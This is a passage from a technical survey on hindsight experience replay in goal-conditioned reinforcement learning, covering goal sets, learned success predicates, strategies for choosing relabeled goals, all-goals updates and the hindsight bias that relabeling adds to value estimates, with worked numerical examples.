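This is HER with full-state goals when every entry of q is 1, and HER with a projected goal when q is fixed at chosen features.

GS-HER wraps around an existing goal-conditioned learner. Training repeats these steps:

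1. Draw a transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ from a recorded trajectory.
2. Choose a reference state g by the learner's usual rule, such as a later state in the same trajectory.
3. Draw a query q.
4. Build the goal input from three lists: a masked copy of $s_t$, a masked copy of g, and q itself. In the masked copies, learned filler values replace the coordinates that q marks 0.
5. Compute the success label from $f_{g,q}$ and relabel the transition with it.
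6. Update the learner with its own objective.

The policy also receives the unmasked current state, because it needs the arm's position even when the arm's final pose does not matter. After training, a user supplies a reference state and a query, and can change the query without retraining the policy.

The main version draws queries without using information about what the coordinates mean. It marks every coordinate in 15% of queries and a random selection in another 15%. In the remaining 70%, it marks one to four runs of neighbouring coordinates, each covering 15% to 40% of the state. In the one-cube task a run has at least four coordinates, so the sampler will almost never produce the benchmark's own query, which marks only the three for cube position. Good results on that query therefore depend on generalizing from similar ones. A second version, which Vélez García and colleagues call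 semantic, draws queries over named groups of coordinates such as "object position".

### An example with four coordinates

Let the state be (cube x, cube y, gripper height, gripper speed), with lengths in centimetres and speed in centimetres per second, and let $\epsilon_q = 4$ for every query. A transition in which the robot sets the cube down ends in s′ = (30, 20, 2, 6). The reference state g = (30, 21, 12, 0) comes from later in the recording, after the gripper has risen and stopped. The squared differences are 0, 1, 100 and 36.

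| Query | What must match | Masked distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Everything | 137 / 4 = 34.25 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Cube position | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Gripper height | 100 / 1 = 100 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | Cube y and gripper speed | 37 / 2 = 18.5 | −1 |

The transition is a success for cube position and a failure for the other three queries. The reference state satisfies all 15 possible queries because its distance to itself is 0, and a reference state with 28 coordinates would satisfy more than 268 million for the same reason.

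Because the masked distance is an average, adding features to a goal can make it easier to meet. For example, the state (33, 21, 12, 0) differs from g only by 3 cm in cube x. It fails the query for cube x alone, with a distance of 9, but passes the query for all four features, with a distance of 9/4 = 2.25, because the three exact matches lower the average. The formula allows a different tolerance for each query, which can reduce the problem. Giving each feature its own limit and requiring the state to meet all of them is more reliable, because adding a feature then never makes a goal easier. Vélez García and colleagues do this in one of their evaluations.

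### What goal sets gained and lost

Vélez García and colleagues tested GS-HER with five offline learners. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) imitates recorded actions, and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns to distinguish the states that follow an action from random ones. GCIVL and GCIQL estimate state values and Q-values, and GCDL estimates the number of steps to the goal.

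Across five manipulation datasets, average success was 24.5% with full-state goals, 55.0% with goal sets, and 60.6% with a hand-picked projection that keeps only the features in the official test. In PointMaze, where the state contains little besides the position the agent must match, the corresponding scores were 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%. Goal sets therefore help when the state contains much that is irrelevant to the task.

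The averages conceal large differences between learners. The manipulation columns here are averages over the five datasets, and all numbers are percentages:

| Learner | Manipulation: full state | Goal sets | Projection | AntMaze: full state | Goal sets | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 11 | 39 | 45 | 18 | 44 | 54 |
| CRL | 11 | 34 | 47 | 21 | 28 | 94 |
| GCIVL | 44 | 76 | 82 | 82 | 54 | 91 |
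| GCIQL | 32 | 55 | 74 | 61 | 30 | 65 |
| GCDL | 24 | 71 | 55 | 95 | 93 | 96 |

In manipulation, goal sets beat the projection only with GCDL, a diagnostic learner the team built for this paper. Excluding GCDL, goal sets average 51% and the projection 62%, so choosing the features by hand has a larger advantage than in the headline figures.

In AntMaze, replacing full-state goals with goal sets cut success from 82% to 54% with GCIVL and from 61% to 30% with GCIQL. Over all five learners, success was 50% with goal sets and 55% with full-state goals. The task depends only on the ant's position, but many of the sampled queries concern its joints, so the network probably uses much of its capacity on goals that are never tested. Queries over named groups did better than the main version, reaching 68% with GCIVL and 34% with GCIQL, but still did worse than full-state goals.

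Some of the full-state baselines were also weak. To save computation, Vélez García and colleagues trained for 200,000 updates on large batches instead of the benchmark's one million on smaller batches. On one two-cube dataset, their full-state GCIQL succeeded 2% of the time, whereas Park and colleagues reported 40%. Goal sets raised the 2% to 23%, still below the original result. For CRL in AntMaze, a projection raised success from 21% to 94%, but that is only about the 95% that Park and colleagues had obtained with full-state goals. Other gains remain when compared with the benchmark results. GCIVL with goal sets reached 65% on the same two-cube dataset, compared with 36% in the benchmark.

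Goal design may not be the main obstacle in mazes. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, described goals to the learner by exact shortest-path distances from the maze's map. With these distances, GCIVL averaged 48% success over five maze tasks, compared with 51% with a learned description. When they instead added sine and cosine features of the agent's own position to its input, success in a large AntMaze rose from 32% to 84%. This complicates the GS-HER comparison, because goal sets and the projection both give the network an extra, masked copy of the current state, and some of their effect may come from that copy.

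The main attraction of GS-HER is that one trained network can pursue several kinds of goal. Vélez García and colleagues tested this on a one-cube dataset with GCIQL, using 100 episodes for each predicate:

| What must match | Full-state goals | GS-HER |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position (the official test) | 93% | 100% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and direction | 72% | 99% |
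| Gripper position, direction and opening | 59% | 85% |
| Cube direction | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and direction | 52% | 29% |

Turning the cube stayed hard, and matching both its direction and its position was harder still. Full-state training did better on that combined goal, even though it also tried to match the arm. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few useful examples, or that training on many queries may cause interference. The scores count a match at any step, so 98% for gripper position does not mean the gripper stopped at the goal position that often.

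The query can only specify which coordinates should equal those of a reference state, so it cannot express goals such as "the cube is anywhere left of the line" or "one cube is on top of another, wherever they are". It also requires coordinates with stable meanings, which camera images do not provide.

### When the agent learns the predicate

Sometimes the predicate cannot be written as a formula, for instance when goals are given in language and observations are images. *ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn both the achieved-goal map m and the predicate f. The reward for a relabeled transition is the value of f, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

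Choosing the policy, the state-to-goal mapping m and the success test f together to maximize reward on relabeled attempts can produce useless solutions. For example, if f is 1 for every state and goal, every relabeled attempt succeeds from the first step. All Q-values for relabeled goals then converge to the same number, as they do for an agent that always fails, so the agent learns nothing from the relabeled copies.

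The map m can also collapse. If it returns "pick up the grey box" for every state, the agent's relabeled practice covers only that instruction, even when the predicate is correct. Denamganaï and colleagues call m collapsed over a set of states if it produces at most c different goals for those states. They allow c to exceed 1 because a map that produces only three instructions is almost as useless as a map that produces one.

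ETHER trains m and f through a guessing game. A speaker network describes a state in an invented language, and a listener network gives each of several candidate states s a score z(s, u) for how well the description u fits it. In some rounds the described state is missing from the candidates, and the right answer is "none of these", an option with its own learned score ℓ. The speaker then serves as m, and the listener defines f, which is 1 when z(s, u) ≥ ℓ.

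Denamganaï and colleagues prove that this rules out both failures over the training states, under these conditions:

- Each round includes at least one distractor (a wrong candidate), and any two different states can meet as described state and distractor.
- The loss is zero only when the right answer beats every alternative by a margin ν > 0.
- Some rounds include the described state and others leave it out.
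- The networks reach zero loss on both kinds of round.

To prove this, suppose two different states s and s′ share a description u. When s is the described state and s′ a distractor, zero loss requires z(s, u) ≥ z(s′, u) + ν. With the roles swapped, it requires z(s′, u) ≥ z(s, u) + ν. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ν, which is impossible, so no two states can share a description. When the described state is missing, zero loss requires ℓ ≥ z(s, u) + ν for every candidate s. The predicate is then 0 for every candidate, so it cannot be 1 everywhere.

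Zero loss is an idealization. Denamganaï and colleagues draw distractors independently, so the described state can also be drawn as a distractor, and then no listener can win by a margin. The proof therefore needs a rule against such duplicates. Denamganaï and colleagues also give a version for imperfect networks. If the average loss is ε, at most a fraction 2ε/ν of rounds can contain a state with the same description as the described one.

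The ideal solution also has the same problem as full-state goals, because at zero loss a description fits only the state it came from. A useful goal such as "pick up the blue ball" should fit many states. The theorem does not guarantee that f agrees with the environment's own test for success.

Denamganaï and colleagues tested ETHER in a grid world where the agent must pick up the object named in an instruction. After a million observations, the success rate was 58.0% without relabeling, 67.7% with ETHER and 74.4% with hand-written versions of m and f. The standard errors are four to seven points, so the evidence that ETHER helps is weak. The success rate was only 61.7% with another hand-written map, which described the surroundings whenever the agent held nothing, for example "wall in front, blue box on the right". Its goals were varied and true of the states they described, but the task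 never uses such goals as instructions.

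## Choosing which achieved goals to replay

The achieved-goal map gives a possible hindsight goal for every state in an episode, so a 50-step episode has up to 51. A learner normally replays each transition with only a few of these goals, and the choice affects how fast it learns and sometimes whether it learns at all.

### Four strategies on one trajectory

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules, which they called final, future, episode and random. Suppose a robot has to push a box along a ruler to the 20 cm mark, with a tolerance of 1 cm. The box starts at 0 cm. After the five steps of the episode it is at 0, 4, 9, 9 and 12 cm, because the gripper touches it only in steps 2, 3 and 5. For step 3, which moves the box from 4 to 9 cm, the rules can select these goals:

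| Strategy | Source of the hindsight goals | Candidates for step 3 | Reward for step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode | 12 | −1 |
| Future | k random states from later in the same episode | 9, 9 or 12 | 0 for 9, −1 for 12 |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode | 0, 0, 4, 9, 9 or 12 | 0 for 9, otherwise −1 |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far | Any earlier position, such as 31 | Nearly always −1 |

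The number k is the ratio of relabeled copies to originals. With k = 4, the five steps produce five original tuples and 20 copies, so a fifth of the data keeps the commanded goal. That share falls to 11% when k = 8 and to 6% when k = 16.

The future rule produces more successes than the final rule. Suppose every step of a 50-step episode moves the box to a new place, further away than the tolerance. Under the final rule, only the last step reaches the goal, so 2% of the copies get a reward of 0. Under the future rule, about 9% do, because a transition near the end has few later states to draw from and often draws the one it leads to. The episode rule takes about half its goals from the past, and the episode rarely includes a route back to them. With the future rule, the episode always includes a route to the goal. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural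 Networks* (2018) gives this as the reason successes spread quickly through the value estimates under that rule. Random goals cover more of the goal space, but many are useless or unreachable from the current state, and training may then rely on wrong estimates.

### The 2017 comparison

In the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, every rule except random solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever k was. The future rule with k = 4 or 8 did best on every task, and it was the only one that nearly solved sliding. Performance fell when k rose above 8, and they attribute this to the small share of data that still had the commanded goal.

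Later work supports that explanation. *SUN* (2026), which still uses the future rule, notes that training needs both transitions that reach their goal and transitions that miss it. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020), Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues at first relabeled every sample they drew from the buffer, but learning was often worse than with no relabeling, so they switched to relabeling half. They suspect that the commanded goals supply hard negative examples, meaning goals that the agent tried to reach and missed.

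Andrychowicz and colleagues also concluded that the most valuable goals are the ones the agent will achieve "in the near future", but their comparison does not isolate the effect of distance in time. The future rule samples goals uniformly from the rest of the episode, so in a 50-step episode the goal is 13 steps ahead on average.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) tests the effect of distance directly by varying how far ahead the relabeled goals may lie. Policies trained on a larger share of distant or random goals became worse at reaching nearby ones, and their actions depended less on the goal they received. This makes sense because a single step to the left is strong evidence of where an agent is going if it arrives on the next step, but very weak evidence if it arrives 100 steps later. Vélez García and colleagues compromise with a sampler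 that favours nearer states but still sometimes picks distant ones.

### Goals that were already met

Some relabeled copies mislead the learner even without randomness. In step 1 of the ruler example, the gripper moves without touching the box, which stays at 0 cm. If 0 cm becomes the hindsight goal, the step earns the maximum reward of 0, although the action did not cause that result.

In *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, Manela and Biess (2019) compare this to a footballer who misses the ball at a penalty kick. They also describe a version of the bit-flipping puzzle with an extra action that changes no bits and ends the game. Because the state is the same before and after that action, every hindsight copy of it is a success, and the agent may learn to end the game at once.

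The reward in such a copy is correct, since the gripper should leave the box alone if the goal is for the box to stay where it is. But a neural network can spread the high value to nearby goals, so that missing the box also gets a high value when the target is 3 cm away. This error grows with the number of such copies, which can make up most of the relabeled data early in training, when the gripper seldom touches anything.

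Manela and Biess propose a filter that checks whether s already satisfies the hindsight goal before storing a copy of the transition from s to s′. If it does, the filter discards the copy and goes on to the next goal. In the ruler example, step 1 can no longer use 0 cm as a goal, and step 4, during which the box stays at 9 cm, can no longer use 9 cm. Both steps can still use 12 cm.

They justify the filter by importance weighting, which scales each sample by its frequency in real episodes divided by its frequency in the buffer. They argue that a real episode never contains a transition whose goal is already met, so such transitions get a weight of zero. That is true only if reaching the goal ends the episode. In the Fetch tasks, the episode continues after the goal is reached, and the agent has to learn not to knock the box off its target. The filter discards relabeled examples of leaving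 a well-placed box alone, so the agent can learn this only from episodes in which it reaches the commanded goal.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) uses a similar safeguard for goals made of logical propositions. Its algorithm cuts each episode into stretches that contain no cycles and satisfy the hindsight goal only in their final state.

### Picking the more useful goals

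Manela and Biess combine the filter with a rule for choosing among the remaining goals. It favours goals close to those the agent will have to reach, unless the buffer already holds plenty of them. They divide the space into a grid and score each cell $\tilde g$ by how much of the real goal distribution p(g) lies nearby:

$$\mu(\tilde g) = \int \exp\left(-\frac{\|\tilde g - g\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) p(g)\, dg$$

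Scaling these scores so that they add up to 1 gives a target share $q^*(\tilde g)$ for each cell. If $q(\tilde g)$ is the cell's current share of the hindsight goals in the buffer, its priority is

$$w(\tilde g) = \max\left[\,q^*(\tilde g) - q(\tilde g),\ 0\,\right]$$

A cell that should have 5% of the goals but has 2% gets a priority of 0.03, while one that should have 5% but has 8% would get 0. In practice, the minimum priority is 0.002, so every cell keeps some chance of being chosen. The width σ starts large and shrinks during training.

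This rule fails if objects start inside the region where the goals lie, because the starting positions then get the highest scores. That rules out the Fetch tasks, so Manela and Biess built three two-dimensional games in which a hand or a robot arm picks up a ball and throws it at a distant target. They ran each method 15 times. Plain HER had a success rate near zero in every game. The filter raised it in all three, and adding the priorities raised it further.

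The filter also did more than the priorities to bring the hindsight goals in line with the target shares. In the simplest game, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 2.03 with plain HER, 1.66 with priorities alone, 0.34 with the filter alone and 0.23 with both. Agents without the filter almost never hit the target, but they usually had higher Q-values for their starting states than agents with it. The ball is hard to get hold of in these games, which creates conditions that favor the filter, whereas plain HER succeeds on Fetch pushing without the filter.

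Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, need no knowledge of where the real goals lie. They rank goals by the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a Q-value and its target:

$$\delta = r(s,a,g') + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s',g'), g') - Q(s,a,g')$$

A large gap suggests that the learner can still learn from the sample. An episode of 50 steps contains 1,275 pairs of a transition and a later goal. The method first picks an episode, with a probability that rises with the average size of δ over its pairs, and then picks a pair with probability proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha'}$. Setting α′ to 0 makes all pairs in the episode equally likely, as in the future rule. Favoring large gaps replays some samples too often, so the learner gives them smaller weights in the update.

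Luu and Yoo compared the method with plain HER and with energy-based prioritization, an earlier method that favours episodes in which the object gained more energy. All three used the future rule. The first three columns give the number of environment steps each needed to reach a success rate:

| Method | Pushing, 95% | Pick-and-place, 95% | Sliding, 45% | Final success on sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
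| HER | 925,000 | 1,180,000 | 665,000 | 41% |
| HER with energy-based priorities | 225,000 | 340,000 | 930,000 | 49% |
| HER with Hindsight Goal Ranking | 190,000 | 335,000 | 545,000 | 57% |

Training with ranking took about four times as long as with plain HER and three times as long as with the energy rule, which did nearly as well on two of the tasks. Ranking is therefore most attractive when environment steps are harder to get than computing time, as on a real robot. Of its two stages, ranking goals helped more on pushing and ranking episodes helped more on pick-and-place. On sliding, ranking goals alone did worse than no ranking. Where chance affects outcomes, a large TD error may also be due to luck.

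### Relabeling as inference

A more general approach relabels a trajectory with the task for which it would have been good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning can identify that task because it infers the reward that would explain a given behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues show that hindsight relabeling is a special case of this approach.

Let ψ stand for a task, let $R_\psi(\tau)$ be the total reward that a trajectory τ earns on it, and let p(ψ) be the probability of each task before seeing the trajectory. Write D(τ) for the environment's share in the trajectory's probability, which is the chance of its starting state times the chance of each transition. The maximum-entropy model assumes that an agent pursuing ψ produces τ with probability

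$$p(\tau \mid \psi) = \frac{D(\tau)\, e^{R_\psi(\tau)}}{Z(\psi)}$$

Trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely. The normalizer Z(ψ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is large for tasks that are easy or pay generously. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each task given the trajectory. D(τ) doesn't depend on ψ, so it cancels:

$$p(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\left(R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)\right)$$

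The final rule follows if ψ is a goal state and the reward is −∞ when the episode ends anywhere else and 0 otherwise. The rewards then sum to 0 when ψ is the actual last state $s_T$, which gives $e^0 = 1$, and to −∞ for every other goal, which gives $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The trajectory therefore gets the label $s_T$ with certainty, whatever Z is, provided that p(ψ) gives $s_T$ nonzero probability.

Eysenbach and colleagues say this reward is rarely the measure anyone cares about. If the reward is −1 for each step outside the goal, several labels remain possible. In the ruler example, the rewards sum to −3 for a goal of 9 cm, where two of the steps end, −4 for 12 cm, and −5 for the commanded 20 cm. The normalizer then corrects for how hard each goal is.

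This correction matters most for tasks that are not goal states. Suppose one trajectory has a reward of 10 on task A and 1 on task B, and another has 8 on A and 3 on B. A rule that picks the task with the highest reward labels both trajectories A, so B is left with no data. If these two trajectories are also the sample for estimating Z, then log Z is about 9.4 for A and 2.4 for B. Subtracting log Z gives the second trajectory −1.4 on A and 0.6 on B. If the tasks were equally likely beforehand, the second trajectory is now labeled B with a probability of 88%, and the first is labeled A with the same probability.

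A replay buffer usually stores single transitions, so the practical algorithm replaces the summed reward with a Q-value and estimates Z from the other transitions in the batch. The algorithm can therefore give a transition a goal that its own episode never reached. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded one path from A to B and another from C to D that crossed it. The final-state rule pairs the start at A only with B, while the inference rule also pairs it with D. Only the agent trained with the inference rule learned to reach every goal.

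On six goal-reaching tasks, agents that chose goals by inference learned at least as fast as those that used the final, future or random rules. On much sparser versions of two of the tasks, only the agents using inference made progress. The future rule in these experiments drew goals only from the next four states, so the results don't compare inference with the 2017 version. Random goals worked surprisingly well once the team had tuned the number of updates per environment step, and on some tasks they worked better than the final rule.

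The method also learned faster than random relabeling on three tasks that the usual rules do not cover: one with a fixed list of 32 targets, one with a walking robot whose reward mixes features such as speed and torso height, and a reaching task that specifies both the target and the tolerance.

### Updating every goal at once

A learner can also avoid the choice by updating all the goals. In the method of Matthews and colleagues, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), the network receives only the state and outputs a table of Q-values with a row for each goal and an entry in the row for each action. After a transition from s to s′, the learner checks which goals s′ satisfies and updates the entry for the action taken in every row:

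$$L = \sum_{g} \left( r(s',g) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')_g - Q(s,a)_g \right)^2$$

The commanded goal does not appear in the loss. The agent uses it only when acting, to select the row for that goal. With 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than training on one goal per transition.

The main test was Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The full game has 512 goals, such as holding three pieces of coal or standing to the left of a tree, and a simpler version has 136. Craftax fits poorly with two assumptions behind HER. The game generates a new world for each episode, so a recorded state is useless as a goal. One state also satisfies many goals at once, most of them trivial, so an achieved-goal map would have to choose among them. HER can still be used in Craftax, and the best version Matthews and colleagues found used one random goal and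 one achieved goal per stretch of experience.

On the simpler game, LEO did worse than its base algorithm with HER. On the full game, where HER barely helped, LEO did much better, mainly on hard goals. It often did worse on easy goals, probably because the network must compute values for every goal even though the agent needs only one.

Dual LEO also trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network on the same data and chooses actions using a weighted average of the two networks' Q-values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. When trained alone, the ordinary network never learned the goal of holding one piece of coal. In Dual LEO, the LEO network learned a poor policy for this goal early on, and its occasional successes gave the ordinary network enough examples to learn a good one. Another version uses LEO to guide proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard on-policy method, and had the best final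 results on both games.

More updates cannot replace exploration. After a billion steps, Dual LEO with averaged Q-values made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts but almost never made an iron one.

LEO needs a finite list of goals, so for an ant that has to reach points in a maze, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and moved each goal to the nearest grid point. LEO beat all baselines in the smaller maze and roughly matched HER in the larger one. With continuous actions, the policy update needs a separate pass for each goal, which cut training speed by about 70%. A grid also becomes impractical when a goal has many coordinates. The updates are far from the agent's own behaviour, and the Q-values often diverged until the team limited them to the range of possible values.

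### Matching the choice to the task

For moving objects to positions in short episodes, the future rule with k = 4 is a sensible start. The number of hindsight goals that the current state already satisfies is worth logging. If most are already satisfied, the filter is an easy remedy, though some of these samples should be kept when the task requires the object to stay put.

Relabeling should use the goals the agent will have to pursue if these are known and differ from the places it visits. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) trains an agent on a planned series of subgoals and relabels with those subgoals, including ones the recorded trajectory never reached. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), the policy follows subgoals from a planner. Training the critic on future states gave the worst results and worked in only one environment, while training it on subgoals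 from the current plan worked much better.

Offline learners need a mixture of goals because their data contain no commanded goals that could serve as misses. In one setting, *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes 20% of the value function's goals from the current state, 50% from the same trajectory and 30% from the whole dataset. According to Vélez García and colleagues, current-state goals supply immediate successes and random ones supply failures. Manela and Biess discard current-state samples, but these are less risky when the learner estimates the value of states instead of actions, since no action then gets credit for the success.

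In games and other tasks where nothing relevant changes for long stretches, events make better goals than states at fixed intervals. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares the two on four tasks in Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax. Event-based goals did at least as well on every task, and their results depended less on how far ahead a goal could be.

All-goals updates work best with a finite list of goals that a program can check at every step, particularly if many hold at once. If checking them takes a lot of compute, updating a random subset may be enough, because Dual LEO gained little from updating more than about 60% of its goals at each step.

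## How to tell when relabeling biases the value estimates

The final, future and episode rules all pick a goal after the outcome. If chance affects that outcome, they pair a lucky result with the goal it reached and an unlucky result with some other goal. The records for the reached goal then contain too few failures, so the learner overestimates the value of the action that led there. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) compares this error, called hindsight bias, to the psychological bias of the same name, which makes past events look more predictable than they were.

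### Two routes to one goal

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal G and can choose between two routes. A risky action reaches G at once with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise drops the agent into a trap it can never leave. A safe route always reaches G in three steps. The reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the episode ends on arrival, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and G is the commanded goal in every episode.

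The risky action has a true value of 0.5. The safe route has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, because its reward comes two steps later. The agent should take the safe route.

Now suppose the buffer holds N tries of the risky action, and the learner adds k relabeled copies of each. After a success, the only later state is G, so all k copies have G as their goal. After a failure, the only later state is the trap, so no copy has G as its goal. The records for G are therefore:

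| Outcome | Originals | Copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches G | pN | kpN | (1 + k)pN |
| Agent falls into the trap | (1 − p)N | 0 | (1 − p)N |

Q-learning settles at the average target over these records, which is the share of successes among them:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{(1+k)\,pN}{(1+k)\,pN + (1-p)N} = \frac{p(1+k)}{1+kp}$$

With k = 4, this gives the risky action an estimate of 2.5/3 = 0.833. The estimate for the safe route stays at 0.81 because each of its steps has only one possible outcome. The agent therefore picks the risky action and fails half the time on a task it could always complete.

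Collecting more data does not reduce the bias, because N cancels out of the formula. Relabeling multiplies the odds of success by 1 + k, which raises them from 1:1 to 5:1 in this example, where k = 4. The estimate is 0.667 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 3 and 0.9 for k = 8, and the agent's choice changes between k = 3 and k = 4.

Training on many goals makes the error larger. Suppose G is the commanded goal in only a fraction c of the episodes, and the agent tries the risky action equally often in all of them. Every lucky episode supplies k copies for G, but only the episodes where G was commanded can supply failures. This multiplies the odds by 1 + k/c. With c = 0.1 and k = 4, the estimate rises to 0.976.

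*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with a table of Q-values. A robot on a grid could take a short path past an area with a 75% chance of disabling it, or a longer, safe path. After 1,000 episodes with k = 8, HER overestimated the short path's value and took it, while Q-learning without relabeling took the long one. For comparison, the formula above turns a 25% chance of success into an estimate of 75% when k = 8.

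### The general formula

The environment ignores the goal, so it is tempting to assume that the goal of a record reveals nothing about the next state. That is true of a commanded goal, which someone fixed before the agent acted. A hindsight goal depends on what happened, so it does reveal something. Schramm and colleagues quantify this with Bayes' rule. Among the records of action a in state s that have goal g, the next state s′ appears with probability

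$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{\Pr(g \mid s')}{\Pr(g \mid s,a)}\; p(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here Pr(g | s′) is the chance that a transition ending in s′ enters training with the goal g, whether as an original or as a copy. Pr(g | s, a) is the same chance averaged over the next states that action a can lead to from s. The full version also conditions on the commanded goal and the number of steps left in the episode.

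In the two-route example, a transition that reaches G always has G as its goal, so Pr(G | G) = 1. A transition into the trap has G as its goal only if it is an original rather than a relabeled copy, so Pr(G | trap) = 1/(1 + k) = 0.2. The average over the two outcomes is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The chance of success in the records is (1/0.6) × 0.5 = 0.833 and the chance of the trap is (0.2/0.6) × 0.5 = 0.167, both of which match the count.

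Schramm and colleagues believe an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, is invalid because its derivation treats the next state as independent of the goal. That amounts to setting the ratio to 1 everywhere.

The ratio equals 1 if the action has only one possible next state, or if the learner draws the goal without using the outcome. It also equals 1 if chance affects only things irrelevant to the goal, such as a flickering lamp behind a robot pushing a box.

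A deterministic simulator can still produce the bias if the agent cannot observe everything that affects the outcome. For example, if the friction of the table varies between episodes and is not included in the observation, the same push from the same observed state sends a puck to different places, which looks random to the agent.

### Two theorems on when HER is right

Blier and Ollivier prove that HER with the future rule is an unbiased form of Q-learning in deterministic environments. They assume that every state is reachable from every other and that the exploring agent gives every action some chance. The average HER update is then the gradient of a weighted error,

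$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a,g} w(s,a,g)\,\bigl(Q(s,a,g) - y(s,a,g)\bigr)^2$$

where y(s, a, g) is the correct Bellman target. The correct values Q\* are a fixed point, meaning that an agent that already has them gets no push away from them on average. If the number of states is finite, there is no other fixed point.

The proof uses the frequency of each combination of state s, action a, next state s′ and goal in training. In a deterministic environment, s and a determine s′, so the goal adds no information about it. Relabeling therefore changes only the weight w, which is how often the learner updates each entry, and not the target. Reachability and full exploration make every weight positive, so every entry is updated. If a box falls off the table and can't return, the reachability assumption fails, but the targets for the combinations that do occur are still correct.

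The theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will find Q\*, since copies whose goals were already met can still mislead it.

The other theorem concerns an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Plappert and colleagues described a similar action in 2018, which ends the episode after a random jump. They warned that it would look perfect in hindsight, but said they had not noticed the problem in practice. The problem would be unlikely to appear in their own benchmark, because actions in its simulated robot tasks have essentially deterministic outcomes.

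Blier and Ollivier prove that when the freeze action is added to any environment with a finite number of states, every fixed point of HER overestimates the action's value, from every unfrozen state and for every goal. After the jump, the agent stays where it landed, so any goal taken from later in the episode is the landing state. In every copy of the transition relabeled this way, the freeze action therefore reaches its goal.

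The error can be enormous. Suppose there are 100 states, the commanded goals are spread evenly over them, k = 4, and the agent tries the freeze action equally often whatever its goal. For a given goal g, one jump in 100 has g as its commanded goal, and 1% of those jumps land on g. Another one in 100 lands on g by chance, and each of these supplies four successful copies. The apparent chance of landing on g is

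$$\frac{0.01 + 4}{1 + 4} = 0.802$$

while the true chance is 0.01.

In the theorem's setting, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. With γ = 0.9, freezing has a true value of 0.09 for an agent that is not yet at the goal, but the learner estimates it at 7.2. Walking to a goal three steps away and staying there is worth 7.29, and doing the same for a goal four steps away is worth 6.56. So this agent would freeze whenever the goal is at least four steps away. The theorem proves only that the learner overestimates the value of freezing. Whether the agent freezes depends on the values of its other options.

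Blier and Ollivier also tested HER in a continuous space that wraps around at its edges, where random noise disturbs every move. With four dimensions and a freeze action, HER failed, while a goal-conditioned learner without relabeling succeeded. Without the freeze action, HER learned fastest despite the noise. With six dimensions, the learner without relabeling failed because it rarely received a reward, but HER still learned. Small disturbances probably do little harm here because they affect all moves about equally and the agent can correct them on the next step. The bias matters most when the outcome of one action depends on chance and the agent can't undo it.

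### Continuous goals and the network's share of the error

Most robot goals are points in a continuous space, where an achieved goal almost never exactly equals the commanded goal. Schramm and colleagues show that this can make the target unbiased where the agent needs it to be.

Their result requires a Q-function with two goal inputs, $Q(s,a,g_r,g_\pi)$. The policy goal $g_\pi$ is the commanded goal, which determines the actions. The reward goal $g_r$ determines the rewards, and relabeling replaces only $g_r$. When the agent acts, it uses the values with $g_r = g_\pi$.

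Suppose the achieved goals have a continuous distribution. The chance that a hindsight goal exactly equals $g_\pi$ is then zero, so every record with $g_r = g_\pi$ is an original. The learner keeps the original goal with probability 1/(k + 1), whatever the outcome was. The ratio in the general formula becomes

$$\frac{1/(k+1)}{1/(k+1)} = 1$$

and the target is unbiased. If the learned values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, they equal Q\* at the commanded goal.

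A neural network does not treat such close inputs separately. In a version of the two-route example, the commanded goal is the 50 cm mark on a ruler, and a lucky puck stops within a few millimetres of it. The original records, with both goals at 50.0, have an average value of 0.5. The copies have reward goals such as 50.3 or 49.8 and are all successes, so their value is 1. The correct fit to these data drops from 1 to 0.5 at a single point. A network that treats 50.0 and 50.3 as the same number averages N originals worth 0.5 with 0.5kN copies worth 1, which for k = 4 again gives 2.5/3 = 0.833.

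Schramm and colleagues similarly warn that the learned value may stay biased until the agent has gathered an unacceptable amount of data, and that the jump may be hard for a network to represent. They therefore developed a correction by reweighting.

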